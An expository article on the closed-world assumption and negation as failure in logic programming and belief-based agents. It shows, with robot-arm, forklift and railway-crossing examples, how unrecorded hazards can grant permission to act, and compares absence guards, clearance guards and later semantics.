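# Closed-world assumption and negation as failure: how unrecorded hazards become permissions

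## How a missing fact can let a dangerous action through

Under the closed-world assumption, anything that does not follow from the recorded facts counts as false. Negation as failure is the corresponding test inside a program, where "not p" succeeds when the attempt to prove p fails. Raymond Reiter and Keith Clark gave the two ideas their standard form in 1977 and 1978. Databases, the programming language Prolog and many languages for writing agents (programs that choose their own actions) rely on them. A gap in a database usually gives somebody a wrong answer, but an agent may also act on that answer.

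Consider a robot arm in a fenced work cell, under the rule "run the arm unless a person is in the cell". A camera watches the cell, and a program turns its images into statements that the arm's controller can look up. In the style of Prolog, the rule reads:

`run(arm) :- not person(cell).`

The sign `:-` means "if". The whole line is a rule, whose conclusion follows whenever its conditions hold. `person` is a predicate, the name of a property, and `person(cell)` stored on its own is a fact, which records that somebody is in the cell. A query checks whether a statement follows from the stored facts and rules. An agent's belief base is the set of facts and rules it consults when deciding what to do. A plan's guard is the condition on beliefs that must hold before the plan may run, here `not person(cell)`.

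The belief base receives facts about the cell as percepts, which come from sensors or from a program that interprets sensor data. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool describe this step as translating sensor data into literals, which are simple statements like `person(cell)`. Because the belief base depends on this step, it can lack `person(cell)` even when somebody is standing in the cell.

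### The four cases

A person is in the cell or not, and the belief base contains `person(cell)` or not. That gives four combinations.

| In the cell | In the belief base | Guard `not person(cell)` | The arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person | `person(cell)` | fails | stands still, rightly |
| nobody | `person(cell)`, out of date or mistaken | fails | stands still for no reason |
| nobody | no entry | passes | runs, rightly |
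| a person | no entry | passes | runs with somebody inside |

An out-of-date entry wastes production time but hurts nobody. The danger arises when a person is present but unrecorded. The controller then has the same belief base and runs the same query as it would for an empty cell with no entry, so it gets the same result. A better way of evaluating the guard would not help, because nothing in the belief base distinguishes the two cases.

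The entry can be missing for many ordinary reasons. The camera cable may have come loose, or the person may be standing behind a pallet. The controller may have restarted a second ago and received no percepts yet. Or the vision program may record people as `human(cell)` while the guard checks for `person(cell)`.

None of these need produce an error message. A failed lookup is an ordinary result, and on a normal working day it is what lets the arm do its job. Prolog systems do catch a related mistake, which is calling a predicate that has no definition. The SICStus Prolog manual entry *Undefined Predicates* distinguishes such predicates from those that are defined but currently have no clauses (facts or rules). By default, calling an undefined predicate raises an exception, since typing errors easily cause such calls. Calling a defined predicate that has no clauses does not. Similarly, in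 Quintus Prolog, if a program has declared a predicate dynamic, so that its facts can be added and removed while the program runs, a query on it simply fails when there are no facts.

The first run would probably expose a guard that misspelt the predicate as `persn(cell)`. But `person` has to be dynamic because people walk in and out of a work cell, so the protection against undefined predicates would not catch a camera that never delivers any facts about `person`.

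A death at a water-bottling plant in December 2015 followed a similar pattern. The plant's driverless forklifts had sensors to detect objects or workers in their path. The CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* explains that the vehicles were designed to stop until somebody removed the obstruction. According to Claims Journal's *NIOSH: Robots that Work Alongside Humans Bring New Safety Hazards* (2019), a 45-year-old worker left the power on and reached below the forks to pull out a strip of plastic that was interfering with the sensors. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift reactivated, lowered its forks and crushed him. Its control software may have looked nothing like a logic program, but the removal of its reason for stopping seems to have been enough for it to move, even though a man was still under the forks.

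### Two wordings of the same rule

Suppose the vision program can also deliver the fact `clear(cell)` after it has looked at the whole cell and found nobody. The safety rule can then take either of two forms:

`run(arm) :- not person(cell).`

`run(arm) :- clear(cell).`

In conversation these two rules would pass for the same instruction, but when the belief base is empty, their wording alone decides whether the arm moves. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that does not follow from the belief base counts as false, so `person(cell)` and `clear(cell)` are both false. The first rule therefore runs the arm, while the second keeps it still.

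A guard of the first form, which passes when no hazard is on record, may go by the name *absence guard*. A *clearance guard* passes only when the record states that the hazard is absent. (Later logics write such a statement as an explicit negative, `~person(cell)`, in place of a separate word like `clear`.)

The danger comes from combining the closed-world assumption with a rule that states the hazard as an exception. If the rule instead required a recorded clearance, the arm would stay still whenever that record was missing, even under the closed-world assumption. And if the absence of `person(cell)` meant only "unknown", the condition "no person in the cell" would remain unproved and the arm would wait.

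Programmers still have good reasons for stating hazards as exceptions. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, in the section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, works through a house's wiring with three switches and two circuit breakers. The user reports only which switches are up and which breakers are broken. If the user enters only that switches 2 and 3 are up, the program infers that switch 1 is down and both breakers are fine. This saves typing when "down" and "fine" are the normal conditions. But as the textbook explains, it works only if users leave a switch out because it is down, and never because they don't know its position. If somebody forgot to report that switch 1 was up, the program would infer that the current was in the wrong wire and that a live wire was dead.

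The rule for the breakers in that example has the form "a breaker is fine if it is not provably broken". The same form can creep into the robot cell:

`clear(cell) :- not person(cell).`

With this line in the belief base, the guard `clear(cell)` behaves exactly like an absence guard, although it looks like a clearance guard. Anyone who reviews the arm's plans without tracing where `clear` comes from would miss this. A guard counts as a clearance guard only if some positive observation must precede the entry it checks.

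A clearance guard can still fail. The vision program may miss a crouching worker and record `clear(cell)`, or a worker may walk in a minute after the program records it. In both cases, the arm will run unless something removes the entry in time. The guard protects against missing sensor reports but not against false or outdated ones, and it leaves the arm idle whenever a report is missing.

### Why a timetable may be read as closed

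Under the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, a statement that the record neither proves nor refutes is unknown. This would be a tedious way to read many records. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline's database. Someone who finds no entry saying that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse will correctly conclude that it does not.

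Reiter's smaller example shows how much a database would have to store under the open reading. Four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C, can form twelve pairs, and the table lists four of them as "teaches". Asked who does not teach student B, a reader would answer c and d, since only a and b appear next to B. On the open reading the answer is nobody, because the table doesn't record that c and d do not teach B. To get the expected answer, the database would have to store the other eight pairs as explicit negatives. A real timetable would need many more, because unconnected pairs of cities vastly outnumber connected ones.

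Staff lists work the same way. In an example from a University of Texas lecture page, if a company's database shows no employee over 80, the company probably has none.

Reiter held that a missing fact can be treated as false only if the record's keepers have no gaps in their knowledge of the subject. *On Reasoning by Default* adds that airline schedules are designed for this closed-world use, then shows how the inference can fail. If nobody knew whether Air Canada flew directly from Vancouver to Chicago, the missing entry would still lead to the conclusion that it did not.

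The closed-world assumption works for timetables and staff lists for practical reasons: omissions are rare, and somebody has a motive to correct them. An airline decides which flights exist and publishes the list itself, and an employee missing from the payroll will complain at the end of the month. In a work cell, a person's entry is recorded only after they walk in, and only if a sensor detects them. Nobody inside the cell can see that the entry is missing. Applying the rule "run unless a person is in the cell" to the sensor's output assumes that the sensor detects everyone. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the sensor was built and where it points, neither of which is part of the rule.

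### Agents with beliefs, and proofs about them

Many of the agents for which this matters follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which a program is built from beliefs, goals and plans. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a BDI agent as one that turns information about its environment into logical statements and uses them to choose among a set of plans. In the general form given in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025), a plan names a goal, one or more guards and a sequence of actions, and the agent may adopt it only when the guards hold. An agent "believes" a statement, in the technical sense used here, if it can prove the statement from its belief base. Other University of Liverpool notes accordingly explain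 "not φ" as "the agent does not believe that φ is true". *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) points out that these beliefs may be a partial or inaccurate view of the environment.

Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks whether every run of a system model satisfies a stated property. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as M ⊨ φ, meaning that the model M satisfies the specification φ. If some run breaks the property, a model checker can return that run as a counterexample. For BDI agents the property can refer to beliefs, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) recommends checking that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Checking beliefs spares the engineers from modeling the real world, but it also means that the property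 "the arm never runs while the agent believes a person is in the cell" holds in all four cases of the table, including the one with an unrecorded person inside.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) shows the pattern in working code for a nuclear inspection robot, which has a small BDI agent as an independent safety system. A laser scanner measures distances, and when the shortest one falls below 5 centimetres, the interface adds the percept `too_close` to the agent's belief base. The agent's only plan sends a stop signal and then records the belief `stopped`. Another program sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It forwards every velocity command unchanged until a stop signal arrives, replaces commands with zero while the stop is in force, and resumes forwarding when no new stop signals come in.

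In other words, the robot may move unless something reports an obstacle, which is an absence guard split across two programs. It worked well in the laboratory, where the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions and shifted obstacles during the run. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle inside the threshold. If the scanner had delivered no readings, however, there would have been no `too_close` and the agent would have sent no stop signal, though the navigation software used the same scanner and might have halted the robot independently. A clearance version would forward commands only while fresh "path clear" messages kept arriving, so it would halt the robot whenever the connection dropped.

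Benjumea and colleagues also model-checked the agent, verifying that whenever it believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. They left sensor processing out of the verification. If the scanner misses an obstacle, the agent never forms the belief `too_close`, and the property still holds while the robot keeps driving.

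## 1977–1978: Reiter and Clark treat what cannot be proved as false

Prolog programmers drew conclusions from missing facts before anyone had a theory to justify them. *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming* (Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens, 2017) dates the addition of "not" to the Marseille Prolog system to 1975. Logicians at the time read a Prolog program as a list of "if" statements, and no negative conclusion follows from such a list. For instance, "somebody is in the cell if the camera detects them" never implies that the cell is empty. Yet many of the negative conclusions that programmers drew using "not" were plainly sensible. Reiter justified such conclusions for databases in 1977, and Clark justified them for logic programs in *Negation as Failure* (1978). Both justifications add statements to the record that nobody had entered.

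### The negatives that Reiter adds

An atom is a simple statement such as `person(cell)`, and a ground atom is one without variables. Given a database DB, Reiter collects the negation of every ground atom that DB does not prove:

EDB = { ¬p : p is a ground atom and DB ⊬ p }

Under the closed-world assumption, an answer is anything that follows from DB and EDB together. Suppose the work cell has a left and a right half, and the database contains only `person(left)`. Then EDB contains `¬person(right)`, so the answer is that nobody is on the right. Every ground atom is decided, because DB proves it or EDB contains its negation. An agent that reasons this way never gets "unknown" as an answer, so it never has that reason to wait.

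For any realistic database, EDB would be far too big to store. Reiter showed that a program can instead look up the positive facts and subtract. For example, it can find the teachers who do not teach student B by taking all the teachers and removing those listed with B. He also proved that looking up a single atom without negation gives the same answers under the closed-world and open-world assumptions, as long as DB and EDB do not contradict each other. A clearance guard therefore works the same under both.

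Reiter gives an example in which three cubes and two pyramids stand on a table, and five facts record what rests on what. To answer questions about the scene, an ordinary theorem prover would also need eight specific negative facts, such as "cube 1 does not support cube 2", and seven general ones, such as "no pyramid supports a block". With the closed-world assumption, a program can answer the same questions without these fifteen negatives.

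The number of entries saved depends on which facts the designer records. *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman, 1990) discusses a firm with five orders. If one order is late, the firm records it under `DELAY`, and a missing entry means "on time". If four are late, recording the one punctual order under `ON-TIME` takes fewer entries, and a missing entry means "late". Recording whichever state is rarer takes the fewest entries. People are rarely inside a work cell, so a designer trying to save entries would record `person` and let a missing entry mean an empty cell, which is how an absence guard comes about. A safety engineer would choose by the harm a mistake could cause and let a missing entry mean the rare, dangerous state.

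The assumption also makes recorded negatives useless for answering questions, at least in Horn databases, where it works best. A clause is Horn if, written as alternatives joined by "or", it contains at most one atom without a negation. Ordinary facts and rules with a single conclusion contain exactly one, so they are *definite* clauses. Prohibitions and negative facts contain none. Reiter proved that a consistent Horn database stays consistent when EDB is added, and that a database of definite clauses is always consistent, with or without EDB. He also proved that the negative clauses in a consistent Horn database do not affect closed-world answers.

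Under the closed-world assumption, a vision program might inspect the whole cell, find nobody and store `¬person(cell)`, but the arm's guard would give the same result if the camera were unplugged. Reiter still thought negative knowledge was useful for catching bad updates. If cube 3 rests on cube 2 and somebody enters that cube 2 rests on cube 3, only a negative rule reveals the conflict.

The added negatives are certain to be true of the cell only if knowledge of the cell is complete, a condition that airline timetables roughly meet. Reiter thought most applications met it, but he was writing about systems that answer questions.

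### Somebody on the left or on the right

Incomplete knowledge can do worse than produce a false answer. Suppose a light barrier at the gate has counted one person in and nobody out, so the database contains:

`person(left) ∨ person(right)`

The clause `person(left) ∨ person(right)` has two unnegated atoms, so it is not Horn. A database containing only this clause proves neither `person(left)` nor `person(right)`, since the person may be on the other side. EDB therefore contains both `¬person(left)` and `¬person(right)`. Together they mean that nobody is on either side, which contradicts the clause. Reiter gives this example in abstract form, as Pa ∨ Pb.

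In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including both "run the arm" and "do not run the arm". A real controller would probably never detect the contradiction. If each half of the cell had its own arm, and each arm's guard checked only that half, both lookups would fail and both arms would start, one of them next to the person the light barrier had counted in.

In 1982 Jack Minker proposed a *generalized closed-world assumption* that avoids this by adding ¬p only when p is false in every minimal model of the database. A model is a way the world could be that makes every statement in the database true, and it is minimal if no fact can be removed without making some statement false. The light-barrier database has two minimal models, one with a person only on the left and one with a person only on the right. Since `person(left)` and `person(right)` are each true in one of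 them, Minker's assumption adds neither negation. Neither side can then be proved empty, so both arms stay still if their guards require that proof.

Minker's assumption preserves partial evidence of a hazard, but it still treats as false anything the database does not mention. If the cell also has a roof walkway, `person(walkway)` is false in both minimal models, so the walkway counts as empty. If the light barrier fails and the database is blank, the only minimal model has nobody in it, so both halves again count as empty.

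Suchenek and Sunderraman warn that the number of models grows so large that checking all the minimal ones is practically impossible. They also note that Minker's assumption does not capture everything that holds in all minimal models once statements contain "or". In the cell, "at least one side is empty" is true in both minimal models, but Minker's assumption does not add it. Leaving it out seems safer, because a light barrier can miss a second person who walks in close behind the first.

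### Clark requires the search to end

Reiter's definition adds ¬p whenever no proof of p exists, but a program may be unable to determine that there is none. Reiter noted that there may be no algorithm for deciding whether a default rule of this kind applies. Clark's negation as failure is narrower because the attempt to prove p must fail finitely, meaning that the search runs out of options and stops (Apt and Bol, 1994, *Logic Programming and Negation*).

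Take a cell with a camera and a pressure mat in each half. The mats have reported nothing so far.

`person(Z) :- camera(Z).`
`person(Z) :- mat(Z).`
`camera(left).`

`Z` is a variable that stands for any zone. The right-hand arm has the guard `not person(right)`, which Prolog evaluates as follows:

1. It sets the "not" aside and tries to prove `person(right)`.
2. The first rule reduces this to proving `camera(right)`. The only camera fact concerns the left half, so this attempt fails.
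3. The second rule reduces it to proving `mat(right)`. There are no clauses for `mat`, so this attempt fails as well.
4. No rules remain. `person(right)` has finitely failed, so `not person(right)` succeeds and the arm may run.

Clark justified the last step with what he called the completed database, now usually known as the *completion* of a program. One gathers all the clauses for a predicate, joins their conditions with "or" and replaces "if" with "if and only if". The three lines above become:

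person(Z) ↔ camera(Z) ∨ mat(Z)
camera(Z) ↔ Z = left
mat(Z) ↔ false

The completion makes a predicate with no clauses false of everything, so the last line, `mat(Z) ↔ false`, means that nobody is standing on any mat. The completion also includes equality axioms, under which different names stand for different things, so left ≠ right. Therefore `camera(right)` and `mat(right)` are both false, which makes `person(right)` false too.

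Clark proved that negation as failure is *sound* with respect to the completion, meaning that if a ground atom A finitely fails, then ¬A is a logical consequence of the completion. In *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (1983), Jaffar and colleagues proved the converse for Horn programs, that if ¬A follows from the completion, then A finitely fails.

The soundness theorem guarantees only that the arm's conclusion is true wherever the completion is true. The programmer wrote the "if" half of each line, and the completion added the "only if" half. Notes from the University of Edinburgh describe this as the assumption that the clauses cover all possible reasons for an atom to be true. In the cell, this means assuming that if neither the camera nor a mat has reported a person, no one is there. If a mat's cable has come loose, `mat(Z) ↔ false` is false about the cell, and the theorem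 no longer guarantees that the arm's conclusion is true.

Denecker and colleagues state a condition under which this gap does not arise. If a theory always proves either p or ¬p, and the search for p would find any proof that exists, then a failed search establishes ¬p in the ordinary sense. The three "if" statements about the camera and mats fall far short of always proving one or the other.

If the camera software records `camera(bay1)` for the half that the arm's program calls `left`, the search for `person(left)` fails. The completion also supports this result, because under its equality axioms `bay1` and `left` are different places.

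Reiter's assumption and Clark's rule come apart when a search goes round in circles. Suppose two rules make each half of the cell count as within reach if the other half does:

`reach(left) :- reach(right).`
`reach(right) :- reach(left).`

Neither atom has a proof, so Reiter's assumption makes both false. Prolog would loop between the two rules forever. The completion doesn't settle the question either, since both atoms could be true or both false. An arm waiting for `not reach(left)` would never start. That is safe, though probably only until a programmer adds a time limit and treats a timeout as a "no".

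### One recorded empty zone hides the occupied ones

Prolog can also give a wrong answer that does not follow even from the completion. The following program seems cautious because it treats a zone as occupied unless somebody has recorded it as empty. In Prolog, `\+` denotes negation as failure.

`occupied(Z) :- \+ empty(Z), zone(Z).`
`zone(left).`
`zone(right).`
`empty(left).`

The right half has no `empty` entry, so it should count as occupied, and the query `occupied(right)` succeeds. But the query `occupied(Z)`, which should list all occupied zones, returns none.

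Prolog works through the conditions from left to right. When it reaches `\+ empty(Z)`, the variable Z does not yet stand for a particular zone, so Prolog checks whether *anything* is empty. It finds `empty(left)`, so the negated condition fails and the query ends before Prolog reaches the list of zones, without returning any of the occupied ones.

Suppose the arm's program goes on to use the result:

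`anyone :- occupied(Z).`
`run(arm) :- \+ anyone.`

The arm now starts, although a zone without a clearance should have kept it still. Testing might well miss the error. With no `empty` facts, `\+ empty(Z)` succeeds and the query correctly lists both zones. Queries about a named zone also give the right answer.

Apt and Bol illustrate the same fault with numbers. A program defines a number as positive if it is not zero, and records that 0 is zero. When Prolog searches for a positive number, it finds none, although it confirms that any particular number other than 0 is positive. They conclude that Prolog is not "sound". Clark had ruled out this error by allowing a program to evaluate a negated condition only when the condition contains no variables, but most Prolog systems do not enforce that restriction.

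Swapping the two conditions fixes the rule, because `zone(Z)` then picks out a zone before `\+ empty(Z)` checks it. In their *Computational Intelligence* lecture slides, Poole, Mackworth and Goebel give a general remedy, which is to delay a negated condition until its variables have values. If they never get values, the query *flounders*, and a program cannot validly conclude anything from it. According to Apt and Bol, a query cannot flounder if every variable in the query and in each clause also occurs in a condition without negation, which a programmer can check in advance. The faulty rule passes this check, because Z occurs in `zone(Z)`. Its logic was fine, and only the order in which Prolog evaluated its conditions caused the error.

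### What happens when hazard facts disappear

Apt and Bol define an inference relation as *monotonic* if whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from every larger set. Ordinary logic has this property, but negation as failure is *non-monotonic*. For example, `not person(cell)` follows from an empty database but no longer follows once somebody adds `person(cell)`. Deleting a fact can also create a new conclusion.

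Apt and Bol contrast a timetable, whose information is complete, with cases where a reasoner has incomplete information and jumps to a conclusion it may later have to withdraw. For example, one may assume that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. Reiter describes a travel consultant that assumes a trip starts in Palo Alto and has to replan part of it when it learns that the traveller is in Los Angeles. A travel plan can be revised, but if a controller learns about a person only after the arm has swung, withdrawing its conclusion comes too late to help.

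For a large class of programs, one can tell in advance which way a missing hazard fact will push the decision. A program is *stratified* if its predicates can be arranged in layers, with each rule using negation only on predicates from lower layers. This excludes `run :- not run`, whose completion is inconsistent. It also excludes a pair of rules that Reiter discusses, "if A is unprovable, conclude B" and "if B is unprovable, conclude A", where the result depends on which rule comes first. A stratified program has a standard meaning, which one can work out from the bottom layer up.

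If at least one path through the rules leads back from `run` to `person`, and every such path contains an odd number of negations, then deleting `person` facts can add permissions to run but can never remove one.

To see why, we can divide the predicates on these paths into *warnings*, whose paths to `person` all have an even number of negations, and *permits*, whose paths to `person` all have an odd number. No predicate can have paths of both kinds, because then `run` would too. `person` is a warning, with zero negations, and `run` is a permit. The claim is that deleting `person` facts can only shrink the set of warnings that follow from the program and can only enlarge the set of permits.

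The proof takes the layers in order, starting with the lowest. A rule that concludes a permit can contain only unnegated permits, negated warnings, and conditions unrelated to `person`. The negated warnings lie in lower layers, where the set of warnings has shrunk or stayed the same, so every "not" that succeeded before the deletion still succeeds, and each old derivation of a permit still works. Rules that conclude warnings contain unnegated warnings and negated permits. The set of permits in lower layers has grown or stayed the same, so any "not" that succeeds after the deletion also succeeded before it, and any warning that still follows also followed before. Since `run` is a permit, the deletion removes no permissions, but it can add one, as with the rule `run(arm) :- not person(cell)`.

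Counting negations works however the programmer words the rules. `run :- not stop` with `stop :- person(cell)` contains one negation, as does `run :- clear` with `clear :- not person(cell)`. A dropped camera frame, a restart and a filter that discards uncertain detections each remove `person` facts. In either program, losing those facts can only push towards running the arm, so the errors cannot cancel out.

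If permission depends on recorded `clear(cell)` facts without negation, losing those facts can only take permissions away. But programs often keep old facts in force by default. Reiter describes a *frame default*, under which every action leaves things as they were unless the program can prove otherwise. A clearance recorded at 9:00 therefore still holds at 9:05 unless the program can prove that a person has entered. Permission now depends on the record of entries through one negation, so if an entry record is lost, the arm keeps running.

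The result does not cover programs with paths of both kinds. For example, an arm might have a slow teaching mode that requires a recorded person holding a switch, and in that mode losing the `person` fact could stop the arm. The result also does not cover faults in how Prolog runs a program, such as endless loops or the unbound variable. Within those limits, a reviewer can count the negations by reading the rules, without running them, but has to include every program between the sensor and the motor. In the nuclear inspection robot, the only negation is in the program that forwards velocity commands unless a stop signal arrives, so a reviewer who read only the agent's plan would miss it.

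## 1985–1991: a third truth value and a second kind of negation

Under Reiter's assumption, every atom is either true or false, even if no sensor has reported on it. An obvious repair is to add a third truth value, "undefined". Melvin Fitting did this for logic programs in 1985, and in 1991 Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf published a refinement, the *well-founded semantics*. Neither would stop the robot arm when a camera fails, because both still count an unreported person as absent. In work set out in full in 1991, Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz instead added a second negation, with which a program can record that something is false. Having no record either way can then mean "unknown".

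### What the third value does

Fitting used truth tables that the logician Stephen Kleene had devised for computations that may never return an answer. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves undefined unchanged. For "and" and "or", the order of p and q makes no difference:

| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | undefined | undefined | true |
| true | false | false | true |
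| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| undefined | false | false | undefined |
| false | false | false | false |

In the work cell, a person counts as present on the right if the camera or the pressure mat detects one there. Suppose `camera(right)` is false and `mat(right)` is undefined because the mat's cable has come loose. `false or undefined` evaluates to undefined, so `person(right)` is undefined, and so is the guard `not person(right)`. An arm that runs only when its guard is true would stay still. If the camera had detected someone, `person(right)` would be true despite the loose cable, because `true or undefined` evaluates to true.

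The tables therefore handle a missing sensor report sensibly if `mat(right)` is undefined, but Fitting's semantics does not leave it undefined. It starts with every atom undefined and applies the rules repeatedly. An atom becomes true once all the conditions of one of its rules are true, and false once each of its rules has a false condition. When a pass changes nothing, the atoms still undefined stay that way.

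Here is the cell program again, with an arm in each half:

`run(Z) :- not person(Z).`
`person(Z) :- camera(Z).`
`person(Z) :- mat(Z).`
`camera(left).`

| Pass | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `camera(left)` | `camera(right)`, `mat(left)`, `mat(right)` |
| 2 | `person(left)` | `person(right)` |
| 3 | `run(right)` | `run(left)` |

`mat(right)` has no rules, so "every one of its rules has a false condition" holds trivially, and the atom becomes false in the first pass. If the camera's cable also comes loose, `camera(left)` disappears from the program and becomes false in the same way. After three passes, both arms have permission to run and no atom is undefined.

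The well-founded semantics differs in how it makes atoms false. It uses an *unfounded set*, a group of atoms that could only support one another. More exactly, every rule for every atom in the group must have either a condition that is already false or an unnegated condition that belongs to the group. All the atoms in the largest such group become false together. In the cell program, `person(right)` now becomes false in the first pass, along with the camera and mat atoms it depends on, but the final result is the same.

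The two semantics give different results for the looping rules under which each half of the cell is within reach if the other half is. Fitting's semantics leaves both `reach` atoms undefined, so an arm with the guard `not reach(left)` gets no permission to run. The well-founded semantics makes both atoms false because they support only each other, so the arm may run. That result is correct about reachability if the program has all the facts. Schlipf (1992), in *Formalizing a logic for logic programming*, stated the premise behind negation as failure, that a true atomic fact must be demonstrably true. Both the well-founded semantics and Clark's rule rely on that premise.

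Under the well-founded semantics, "undefined" comes from rules that run in a circle through a negation. Two arms that share a workspace might each have permission to run if the other does not:

`run(a) :- not run(b).`
`run(b) :- not run(a).`

Both atoms stay undefined, however good the sensors are. Denecker and colleagues give an example from access control. The owner of a file can delegate access to others, and anyone with access can delegate it further or block somebody. If the owner gives access to an agent who then blocks himself, the agent has access exactly when he has none, so his access is undefined. The fault lies in the definition of access rather than in a missing record.

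Denecker, Lierler and colleagues report in *A Tarskian Semantics for Answer Set Programming* that circles of this kind have become very rare in the definitions that programmers write in answer set programming, a family of languages descended from Gelfond and Lifschitz's work. A stratified program has none, so every atom in it is either true or false. In practice, the third value may therefore never occur in a controller that uses three-valued logic, though a reviewer could easily suppose that it covers sensor failures.

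A programmer can make it cover them by declaring a predicate open. In the language that Denecker, Lierler and colleagues propose, each group of rules defines certain predicates and treats the others as *parameters*. The closed-world assumption applies only to the defined predicates. If Q is a parameter, the rule "P if Q" allows two situations, one in which P and Q are both true and one in which both are false. If `mat` is a parameter in the cell program, the program leaves open whether somebody is standing on the right-hand mat. It then cannot prove that the right half is occupied or that it is empty, so an arm that moves only when the right half is proved empty stays still.

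In the well-founded semantics, a programmer can get a similar effect with the rule `mat(right) :- not mat(right)`, which makes the atom undefined. But something has to add the rule when the mat stops reporting, so the controller must first detect that it has stopped.

### Recording that something is false

Gelfond and Lifschitz kept negation as failure unchanged and added strong negation. A *literal* in their programs is an atom such as `train` or its strong negation, `¬train`. Either can be a fact, the conclusion of a rule or a condition, and `not` can precede either in a condition. So `not ¬train` means that the program has not established that there is no train.

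A program's *answer sets* define its meaning. To test whether a set of literals X is an answer set, one deletes every rule with a condition `not L` where L is in X, then removes all `not` conditions from the remaining rules. X is an answer set if it contains no contradiction and is a minimal set that satisfies the resulting rules. For example, the program for the two arms that share a workspace has two answer sets, one in which only arm a runs and one in which only arm b does.

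Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, quotes Gelfond and Lifschitz's explanation of how to read the result. If a program has a single answer set, the answer to a query A is "yes" if the set contains A, "no" if it contains ¬A and "unknown" if it contains neither. They noted that the last case is an essential difference from their earlier programs without strong negation, where a missing atom was false.

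A rule can still derive a "no" from an "unknown". Gelfond and Lifschitz give the example of the program `¬q :- not p`, whose only answer set is {¬q}. Here p is unknown, and q is false solely because nothing establishes p.

Rules in an answer set program also do not work in reverse. In ordinary logic, "cross if there is no train" and "do not cross" together imply that there is a train. In an answer set program, the rule `cross :- ¬train` and the fact `¬cross` do not yield `train`. That seems sensible, since a driver may have orders not to cross for some other reason.

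A program can express strong negation without the special sign `¬`. Denecker, Lierler and colleagues explain that the standard translation replaces `¬train` with a new predicate, such as `no_train`, and adds a constraint that `train` and `no_train` cannot both hold. Strong negation is thus equivalent to the `clear(cell)` fact of a clearance guard plus an automatic check for contradictions. The logic requires only that the two predicates never overlap, so the programmer decides what counts as evidence for `¬train`.

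### The bus at the railway crossing

A school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is approaching. Schweimeier and Schroeder (2003) compare four ways to write this rule in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*. They credit the example to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and say it first appeared in a 1990 paper by Gelfond and Lifschitz. The table shows what follows from each version of the rule; a dash means nothing follows.

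| Rule | `train` on record | `¬train` on record | Neither on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cross :- not train` | – | cross | cross |
| `cross :- ¬train` | – | cross | – |
| `¬cross :- train` | do not cross | – | – |
| `¬cross :- not ¬train` | do not cross | – | do not cross |

The last column covers a driver whose view is blocked. The first rule sends the bus across, which is why Schweimeier and Schroeder call it dangerous. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example with sensors in place of a driver. When no signal arrives, there may be no train, or the sensors may be faulty. Arias and colleagues would let the bus cross on `¬train` if, for instance, the sensors positively report that the track is free within some safety range.

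The third rule, `¬cross :- train`, produces no conclusion when the driver cannot see whether a train is coming, even though it is a prohibition and looks cautious. The bus then goes if the program using the rule drives unless it finds `¬cross`, but stays if the program drives only when it finds `cross`. The fourth rule forbids crossing until somebody has established that no train is coming, so it holds the bus back in either case.

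Rules that look compatible can also contradict each other when nothing is on record. If a programmer combines the first rule with the fourth, a blocked view leads to both `cross` and `¬cross`, and the program has no answer set. Testing with a visible train or a confirmed empty track would never reveal the conflict. The second and fourth rules are compatible because exactly one of them applies as long as the record does not contradict itself.

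### Closing one predicate at a time

Strong negation also lets a programmer state the closed-world assumption as a rule, for one predicate and no others:

`¬p :- not p.`

Gelfond and Lifschitz pointed out that once a program contains this rule, `not p` and `¬p` are interchangeable in the conditions of other rules. A bus controller might include the rule for `scheduled`, because the railway publishes a complete timetable, but not for `train`, because trains also run late or unannounced. Adding `¬train :- not train` would turn the careful rule `cross :- ¬train` into an absence guard, as `clear(cell) :- not person(cell)` did to the arm's clearance guard.

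A program can also use the opposite default. The rule `train :- not ¬train` makes it assume a train unless it has evidence against one. Even `cross :- not train` then keeps the bus waiting when the view is blocked, because the bus may now cross only if `¬train` has been recorded.

Closing rules often come with a condition attached. In a longer version of the crossing program, Schweimeier and Schroeder let the driver conclude that there is no train if there is no evidence of one and the driver is wearing glasses:

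`¬train :- not train, wear_glasses.`

The glasses stand for a check that the sensor works, which is an improvement over an unconditional closing rule. But such a condition protects only against the failures it specifies. If a building hides the train from a driver wearing glasses, the program still derives `¬train` and the bus crosses.

### Cross, wait or listen

With two negations a program can also react to its own ignorance. Slota, Baláž and Leite (2014), in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)*, take up a three-way version of the crossing that Leite had published in 2003:

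`cross :- ¬train.`
`wait :- train.`
`listen :- not train, not ¬train.`

When the bus lacks information, it can now check. An arm controller could likewise request a fresh camera image before deciding.

Slota and colleagues consider how the record should change over time. Suppose the program contains `train` because a train is approaching. Once the train has passed, that fact is out of date. Replacing it with `¬train` would make the bus cross at once, although one train's passing is no evidence that another isn't coming. Slota and colleagues therefore allow `not train` as an update in its own right. It removes `train` without asserting `¬train`, so the bus goes back to listening. An update language that offers only strong negation cannot return the program to not knowing whether a train is coming.

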